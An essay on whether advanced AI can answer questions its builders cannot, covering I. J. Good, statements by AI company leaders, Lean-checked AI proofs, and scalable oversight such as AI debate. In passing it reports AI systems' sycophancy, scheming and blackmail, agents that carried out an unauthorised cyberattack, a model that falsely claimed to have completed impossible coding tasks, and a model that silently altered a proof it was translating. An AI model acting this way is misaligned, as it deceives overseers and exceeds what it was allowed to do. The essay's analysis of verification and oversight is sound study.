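# Hopes that advanced AI will solve problems its builders cannot

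## What do the builders of AI hope it will answer for them?

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect later versions of it to answer questions that they cannot. They expect it to find cures for diseases and tell companies how to make money. Some also expect it to work out how to keep AI safe and to advise humanity on what to do with it. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, decades before any machine could give useful answers to such questions. It now influences where AI companies invest and how they plan to deal with problems they don't know how to solve.

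Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave one of the plainest statements of the hope that AI will solve its builders' problems in the spring of 2019, three years before the company released ChatGPT. An interviewer asked him how OpenAI planned to earn revenue. He replied that it had never earned any, had no plans to, and had no idea how it might. It had made its investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, a machine able to do whatever intellectual work a person can, it would ask that system to find a way to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said they were welcome to, but that he believed it would happen. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, opens his study of AI business models for the AI Now Institute with this exchange.

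OpenAI released its first product without waiting for such a system. Fortune reported the product in June 2020, about a year after the interview. Merchant writes that OpenAI had no real business model until the image generator DALL-E and ChatGPT, and that it then developed one in a hurry because the products were popular, computing costs were growing, and investors wanted income. OpenAI sold software to large firms and charged other companies for connecting their own programs to its models. For 2024 it projected annualized revenue of $3.4 billion. All of this money came from selling AI, and nobody has shown that any of it came from following an AI's advice.

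In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a 2025 interview by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an interviewer reminded Altman of the remark. Altman replied that OpenAI had several times asked a then current model what the company should do, and that the model had given an insightful answer the staff had missed. He said that people take such talk neither seriously nor literally, and that perhaps they should do both. When Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, said that he too got interesting answers about running his organisation, Altman added, "Sometimes, not always." He did not say what OpenAI had asked, what the model had answered or what decision had followed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the advice was good or merely new. This use of AI is also much more modest than the promise of 2019, because managers who hear an overlooked option from a model and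 then judge it for themselves have not handed the problem over.

OpenAI was still betting on better models, though. Altman said in the same interview that it would not be building data centres so aggressively if today's model were all it would ever have. Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant what he said in 2019, but argues that talk of general intelligence has also been a way for OpenAI to attract investors, customers and staff. That talk may still be true, but OpenAI would have a motive for it either way, so its confidence alone is weak evidence.

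### I. J. Good and the last invention

The hope that machines will solve our problems is older than the AI industry. The British statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

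Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined machines tackling the hardest problems of science while medicine made "giant strides every month". The machines would also make political and economic suggestions, which he thought would be necessary because the machines themselves would cause overpopulation, once disease had gone, and unemployment, once cheap robots did the work. He even expected them to suggest how they should communicate with one another. If the machines made sensible suggestions and came in boxes impressive enough to command respect, humanity would at last have "an effective *deus ex machina*", the god whom Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve a plot that the characters could not. He wanted a single such oracle, under the control of the United Nations, and guessed that it would arrive in 1978.

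*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its most quoted passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

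Researchers now call Good's machine a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. His term "docility" is close to what they call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking.

Good's condition is partly circular. He expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than discover it on their own. But a machine that would answer that question honestly is already under control to a fair degree, so only people who have solved part of the problem can get the answer. The approach could still work, since a little docility might be enough to get advice on how to get more. AI companies' present plans to hand much of alignment research to AI systems rest on roughly this idea.

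Good himself later lost faith. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the famous passage usually leave out both the opening sentence about survival and the condition about docility. Barrat also obtained a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, at eighty-two, to accompany an award. In it Good recalled his opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. His view of the people who would build the machines, and of the rivalry between them, had changed, but he gave no new technical argument.

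### What the builders say now

Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has for years described its programme as first solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, turned to AI for a similar reason. He began as a biologist but concluded that biology was "too complicated for humans", as he recalled in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalled moving to AI in 2014 because he had become convinced that it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research.

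Amodei gives his fullest account of what he expects from AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be an AI agent, meaning it would pursue a task over many steps and take actions along the way, such as running programs, ordering materials or telling laboratory staff which experiment to do next. Amodei expects it to achieve fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten years. He expects this progress to include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

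His confidence falls as the essay goes on. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, and he calls his own suggestions for better government "somewhat vague". He thinks nobody has yet imagined a good way to run an economy in which most people have nothing to sell. He raises the possibility of AI systems handing out resources to people according to what the systems judge it makes sense to reward, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values.

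Altman's hopes in 2025 centred on science too. The Turing test counts a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation; Altman told a16z that his own equivalent was whether AI could do science. He saw the first small examples with OpenAI's GPT-5 and expected important discoveries within two years, though he granted that no model could yet act on the request "Please cure cancer". Asked which further breakthroughs AI itself needed, he said that the current technology would probably go far enough to produce something that would find the next one. This answer, which he called "very self-referential", treats Good's intelligence explosion as a research plan.

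By 2026 the warnings had grown along with the hopes. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published that January, opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. An astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilization only one question, she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei wishes he had the aliens' answer. He also explains that the makers of an AI cannot simply look up what it will do, because they train it, which he compares more to growing something than to building it.

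A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. People then compare different answers from the model, and the developer adjusts it to make the kind they preferred more likely. This second stage, training on human approval, comes close to rewarding the truth where the judges can recognise it. Where they cannot, a pleasing mistake scores as well as a correct answer, or better. One known result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Altman told a16z that sycophancy was technically not at all hard to deal with and that a lot of users really wanted it, which offers little reassurance to anyone who hopes to consult such a system on a hard question.

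Amodei lists sycophancy among the unwanted behaviours that have already appeared in AI systems, along with deception, blackmail and scheming. Scheming means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It is worse than sycophancy because a scheming system would choose its answers to serve its own purpose and conceal that it was doing so. Amodei considers this a real risk, partly because such a fault could arise in training and go undetected in tests. He does not think it is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone.

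In September 2026, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, though in 2024 he had counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI. He also argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to develop more advanced AI could carry progress beyond what people can understand and control, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman agreed and said that pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's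 *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and the assurance that all will go well if everyone does their job, and that he asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is only half fair about the benefits, because Amodei argued the case for biology at length in his 2024 essay. It is stronger about the assurance. Amodei's hope depends most on the claim that good choices can make the risks very small, but this is the claim he argues for least.

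### Three kinds of question, three attitudes

AI's builders hope it will answer three kinds of questions. The first kind is scientific and technical, such as how to cure a disease, prove a theorem, or design a better machine. A trial or a proof can usually show eventually whether such an answer is right, however clever the reasoning behind it.

Much of the question of how to align AI is technical too, but it deserves separate treatment because a model that advises on how to control models might have a stake in the answer. Nobody has that worry about a model that predicts the structure of a protein.

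Other questions concern strategy and value, such as what a company or government should do, how a society should share its wealth, and what is worth wanting. Altman's 2019 question is one of the easier ones, because a firm eventually finds out whether it has made money. Amodei's question about the economy after human work is much harder, because people could watch the results for decades and still disagree about whether the answer was good. Real decisions often involve more than one kind of question. For example, whether to release a new model depends on what it can do, whether it is aligned, and how much risk is acceptable for the sake of the benefits.

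People also differ in how much they hand over to AI. Some use it as a tool. A chemist might have a model rank ten thousand molecules and then test the best twenty in the laboratory, but the chemist still chooses the question and judges the answer. Others treat AI as an oracle, asking it a question and acting on the answer largely because an AI gave it. (In the technical sense, an "oracle AI" is a system designed to act on the world only by answering questions, but people can treat any chatbot this way.) Still others expect rescue. They count on AI to solve a problem that nobody can yet solve, and plan as if the answer were on its way. OpenAI's promise to its investors is one example. Another is the remark by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that he would rather bet on AI to solve climate change than hold AI back.

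The attitudes lead to different losses when the AI is wrong. The chemist loses some laboratory time. Someone who acts on an oracle's bad advice suffers the consequences of that action. A person who waited for rescue also loses the years in which other remedies were available, even if the AI never arrives.

Amodei does not fit neatly into this scheme. He describes AI agents that run the research themselves, which goes beyond consultation, and insists that he is not talking about AI "as merely a tool to analyze data". But he also warns against leaders who talk like prophets of salvation, and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", because experiments take time and laws and institutions get in the way. He expects a great deal from AI, but he also expects a long struggle by people.

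### The case for the hope

The general argument is that many solutions have depended on intelligence, which is scarce, so a large new supply of it ought to produce more of them. People got rid of smallpox and learned to prevent scurvy by thinking and experimenting, and most of what separates modern life from medieval life came about in a similar way. Barrat suspects that Good's optimism came from his own experience, since he had seen computing machines help to defeat one mortal threat and was looking for help against another during the Cold War.

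AI would provide a large supply of intelligence. A university needs decades to produce one good biologist, but a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow. On Amodei's figures, a million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking in one year. The copies could also work on improving AI, which would increase the supply further, as Good foresaw.

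More and faster thinking of the ordinary kind might still fail on a problem that is beyond people. The last part of the argument is that a problem can be too hard for people because of their limits as much as its difficulty. Amodei offers evidence that the limit often lies in the researchers. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another twenty-five years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. The same few researchers tend to make the major discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Amodei infers that with many more researchers of that quality, such discoveries could come ten times as often. Hindsight makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because the ideas that seemed just as promising and led nowhere have dropped out of the history. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes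 of proteins, is harder to dismiss, because it did far better than decades of careful modelling by human experts, though only on one narrow problem.

This makes a good case that AI could answer questions that have defeated people. The case is weaker on when, as the date of 1978 shows, and weaker still on which questions. In a note at the end of Good's 1962 chapter, the editor objected that some problems might hold up even a very good machine for a long time, and that human scientists might draw useful clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The appeal to the record also has a gap, because the people who solved those earlier problems wanted them solved and had to live with the results. Nothing in the history of medicine shows that a mind without those motives would do as well, and whether developers can supply them is the alignment question again.

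Good gave a small example of a computer program that surprised its makers. Most students prove that a triangle with two equal sides has equal base angles by drawing a line down the middle. The program did without the line. It took the triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB, and compared it with itself read backwards, as BOA. OA matches OB, OB matches OA, and the angle between them is the same, so the two triangles are congruent and the base angles must be equal. Good thought this proof was better than anything the programmers would have come up with, although the Greek geometer Pappus had found it in antiquity. Anyone who remembers some school geometry can check it in a minute, even if they could not have invented it. It matters a great deal how many of the answers people want from AI are also easier to check than to find.

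## Can people recognise a right answer they could not have found?

Good's triangle proof is short enough for anyone to check by reading it. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs far too long for that, and mathematicians came to depend on a different kind of program to check them. AI's answers are easier to check in mathematics than in any other field, so mathematics gives a fair idea of how well checking can work at best.

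### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a language in which a person or an AI can write out a mathematical argument so that a computer can check every step. A large part of Lean turns the author's shorthand into plain logic, and a much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that logic line by line. A fluent, confident style might sway a human referee but doesn't affect this check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without understanding the business. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

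OpenAI used Lean to back up its claim of 8 September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that one can, and gives a written proof and a Lean version. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and putting it into Lean and verifying it took another 17. Members of the Lean community then tested the code with checkers they had built themselves, and it passed, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma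 revolução na matemática*.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof in OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that the two contain different arguments. At one point the paper controls a function with four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so Lean has confirmed only a weaker claim than the one in the paper.

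They show how this can happen with an example from school algebra. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a bad proof of this fact and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT corrected the error without mentioning it and returned a Lean proof that works. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

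Bastounis and colleagues do not say OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So mathematicians can be confident of the theorem even though no one has checked the explanation meant for people to read.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. A day after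 publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who caught the error. OpenAI credits its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the majority that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean could not have helped him judge relevance,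 since it can't tell an important theorem from a trivial one.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, and he has a point, because a list of successes doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, does report a success rate for its FrontierMath Erdős collection. On a fixed budget, AI solved two of the 68 open problems. That is impressive for problems mathematicians had not solved, but someone who brought such a problem to an AI would usually not have got an answer.

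Two much larger claims have passed their checks since October. The first concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Part of another Millennium problem is whether the theory is mathematically sound, and OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved that it is. Five outside physicists compared the roughly one million lines of Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not shared with anyone else, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

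Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's model, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This one took a day to certify. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what the community checked:

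1. The statement at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same file.
3. The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

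The first and third items matter as much as the fourth. An AI that can't prove a theorem might instead prove an easier one that looks like it, and checking the proof's logic, however rigorously, would not reveal the switch.

Alpöge has conceded that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out, and warned in a footnote that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Until recently, mathematicians could check a proof only by following its reasoning, which also gave them the explanation, but people can now be certain of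 a result years before they understand why it is true.

Checking proofs by computer is still a great improvement on relying on human referees. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and ended up "99%" sure. Hales then worked from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer check it, as Xataka recounts. AI is making this work much faster. Buzzard had a five-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and de Moura told Superinteressante that an AI did it in 11 days. AI systems that produce more answers than people can read may therefore also make more of those answers checkable.

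### Claims that only the right people can check

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told the *New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory can test whether an enzyme works as claimed, but no experiment on the enzyme can show how much of the discovery came from the AI. An outsider would need to know what the scientists already knew and what they told Claude. In this case, the researchers who felt left out of the story were able to correct it, but they might easily never have heard about it.

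In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The proofs were correct, but nobody had checked whether they were new, and the mistake was caught because Bloom happened to see the announcement. GPT-5 had still done something useful, since scattered papers are hard to find.

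Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may well be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, hardly anyone was better qualified to judge, because these researchers had spent months on the same questions. A reader without that background would have seen working code and a finished paper, and might not have noticed the problems.

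### Why checking is often easier than finding

The hope that people can use answers they couldn't have found rests on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

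Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, extended the idea beyond mathematics in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluation is easier than generation across much of life. A football fan can see who is winning without being able to play, and a buyer can tell a good phone from a bad one without knowing how to make either. Reviewing a scientific paper takes much less time than writing it. If this holds for alignment research, AI systems could do the research and people could judge it.

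Computer science also has problems whose answers are hard to check even once they are found. Suppose a salesman wants a route through fifty towns that is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. If an AI proposes one, he can check it by adding up the distances. But if the AI claims that its route is the *shortest possible*, he would have to show that no other route is shorter. Many of the claims that people care about most are of this second kind. A programmer can run a program to see that it does its job, but a few runs can't establish that it has no hidden flaw. The claim that an AI will never deceive its users is hard to check for the same reason.

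Leike's everyday examples also rely on somebody seeing how things turn out. The buyer knows that the phone is good because it keeps working, and the fan knows who won once the match ends. Peer reviewers don't have that advantage, which is one reason wrong papers get published.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the results, following a distinction Leike drew in 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as drawing a conclusion from a research paper, has no such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

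Fuzzy criteria alone do little harm. Hardly anyone could define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses well. Hard-to-supervise tasks are a bigger problem because human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves must travel through. They had no good evidence for it, but gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Asking a hundred physicists in 1880 would not have helped, because they all shared the mistake.

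Physics recovered because later experiments contradicted the theory. People don't need to recognise the right answer at first sight if they can test an idea and survive being wrong. Psychologists find it harder to test their ideas and have corrected their errors more slowly. The worst case is a decision where the first serious test of a wrong answer could cause a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues fear that judging whether a powerful AI is safe will be such a decision.

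The same piece of work can contain tasks of all these kinds. Testing the Riemann proof was a crisp task. Confirming that Mathlib's statement expressed Riemann's hypothesis took expert judgement, though experts agree on such judgements. Whether mathematicians should spend the next ten years on the ideas in the proof is a fuzzy question, and they may well get it wrong.

### What a checker's approval is worth

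Even a good checker can pass many wrong answers when most of the proposed answers are wrong. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 answers, of which one in five is right, and a human checker passes 95% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones, which would be very good for difficult work. The checker then passes 190 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so about 70% of the passed answers are right.

Now suppose training has made the AI better at producing answers that look right. It finds no more right answers than before, but the checker accepts 60% of its wrong ones.

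| Out of 1,000 answers | Ordinary mistakes | Mistakes optimised to look right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 80 | 480 |
| All answers that pass | 270 | 670 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | about 70% | about 28% |

The checker is as careful as before, but most of the answers it approves are now wrong. The approval rate has risen from 27% to 67%, so if the people in charge measured progress by approval, they would think the AI had more than doubled in quality.

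The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If a share *p* of the answers is right, and the checker passes a share *s* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones, then a passed answer is right with probability

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When right answers are rare, the chance that an accepted answer is right depends mostly on *f*. Suppose that one in a thousand claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. A proof that passed the good human checker above would have only about a 1% chance of being correct. If the checker let through only one wrong proof in a million, the chance would be about 99.9%. This is why mathematicians took 17 million lines of Lean seriously within a day, when they would have ignored another claimed proof in an email.

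The 60% figure is only an illustration, but training on human approval does push models in this direction. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make kinds of mistakes that people don't, which reviewers have no practice in spotting. They cite OpenAI's finding that in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task. People can catch that false claim by running the code, but they have no such check when the task is to judge what a set of experiments implies.

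A second checker helps a great deal if the two make their mistakes independently. In the first column of the table, a second check of the same quality would leave about 180 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so about 96% of the answers that passed both checks would be right. If the second checker accepts exactly the same wrong answers as the first, the figure stays near 70%, no matter how many more such checkers are added. Two copies of one AI model are probably closer to this second case.

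### The client who cannot judge the work

People who can't judge the answers might still hope to choose a good adviser and leave the work to it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) argued that this usually fails. His essay uses a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough about lines to see that the request makes no sense, or to recognise which person is competent. Wentworth thinks that people who delegate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves will by default be in the same position, unable to say clearly what they want or tell whether they have got it. He therefore advises people who hope to outsource alignment research to get better at it themselves.

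The most popular reply, by Jonathan Paulson, was that the argument "proves way too much", because most office work is outsourced thinking and no single person could design an iPhone or a modern airliner. Wentworth answered that such arrangements usually work for other reasons. The manager could have done each piece of the work, or the client is buying a standard product, or the aim is only to keep up appearances. Patients are bad judges of medicine, for example, but doctors can tell to some extent when another doctor is getting it wrong. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done nearly any part of the work on the iPhone, that Tim Cook couldn't, and that this was a major reason why Apple had not made another product as important since, though this is a shaky explanation for one company's history.

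Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that customers can try software and see whether it works. Wentworth replied that his uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, had paid somebody to write a simple app for keeping track of customers, and the app is a mess. Fischer said the uncle hardly needed to know how to code to notice that it was slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know how to code to pick a better developer. So a client may be able to recognise bad work without being able to choose someone who would do it well. For an app the harm is small, because the uncle can live with it or try again.

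A commenter called DirectedEvolution best reconciled the two sides by arguing that a non-expert can outsource a project if success is easy to verify, the project is possible, and the reward is large enough to attract people who can do it. Building a rocket is very hard, but anyone can see whether astronauts have landed on the Moon and come home, so President Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a successful landing without knowing any rocket science. Louis XV could have paid for a smallpox vaccine, but his doctors had no standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

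DirectedEvolution concluded that if people can't hand alignment to AI, they can't solve it themselves either, because either approach requires a way to verify the solution. Wentworth objected that people can verify more as their understanding grows. He also rejected outsourcing the verification plan, because the client from the sketch would be no better at judging a plan for checking lines than at judging the lines. Both accepted that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that an AI is aligned, so their disagreement matters less for alignment today than it seems to. Wentworth's position does give people a reason to keep doing some of the research themselves.

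### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have a more general version of Wentworth's problem. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice can reasonably decide between two experts who disagree, when the novice can't follow the evidence that they argue about. He proposed five things to go on:

- how the experts do when they argue with each other
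- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, for instance through qualifications
- whether either has an interest in one answer
- how often each has been right before

Goldman thought an expert's track record was probably the novice's best guide, because claims can become easier to judge over time. For example, a novice who can't work out the date of an eclipse fifty years ahead can still check an astronomer's prediction by looking at the sky on the day.

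AI systems do well on the track-record test in some fields. If the proof checker Lean has accepted hundreds of a model's proofs, people have some reason to trust the next one. They have much less reason to trust the model on questions where nobody records whether its answers were right, because being good at proofs doesn't guarantee good judgement about which research to fund. Goldman warned that a crowd of experts who simply repeat one guru adds nothing to what the guru said, and agreement among a thousand copies of a model adds similarly little. A model draws no salary, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing the person who asks, which makes the test of interests hard to apply too.

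C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) considers fields where no observable event, such as a predicted eclipse, can show outsiders which expert was right. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise of their own to recognise an expert in it. Morality and the appreciation of art are plausible examples. People on an island can still learn from others, but they have to choose their teachers using the same judgement they hope to improve. If that judgement is poor, they will pick advisers who share its faults, and the advisers' agreement will make them trust themselves more. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. An AI trained on its users' approval could produce one efficiently, since it would adapt to their standards and they would not have to look for an adviser who shared them. Experiments can partly show how people respond to advice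 from AI.

### Letting AI systems argue in front of a judge

The first item on Goldman's list, watching experts argue, is also the basis of a well-known proposal for checking AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that help people judge AI work too difficult for them to judge unaided.

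1. A person asks a question that is too hard for them to answer.
2. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, give opposing answers.
3. They take turns to argue. Each tries to find the weakest point in the other's case and draw the judge's attention to it.
4. The argument narrows until it turns on something small enough for the judge to check.
5. The judge picks a winner, and the developer trains both systems to win more often.

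Suppose one system offers a hundred-page proof with a sign error on page 60. The judge would probably never find the error alone, but the other system can point to the line, so the judge only has to check one sign. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that honesty becomes the best way to win.

Irving and his co-authors also gave a theoretical reason to think that debate could help people judge very hard questions. A judge who can only do quick checks can confirm answers to NP problems unaided. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could correctly decide any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE covers every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who would win a long board game with perfect play. The judge could never examine every possible game, but can watch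 a single one between two perfect players and see who wins.

Debate has been tested with imperfect debaters and with judges who can be fooled. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while two AI debaters who could read them argued for different answers. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because it suggests that arguing for the true answer was an advantage.

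But the judges in that experiment lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. A person facing a superintelligence would also be less capable than it. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, and found that it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

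*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on people who already had opinions about COVID-19. They judged claims about it after either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. Debate made their judgements about 10% more accurate overall. The gain was 15.2% for people who started with mainstream beliefs but 4.7% for sceptics, who had more to correct.

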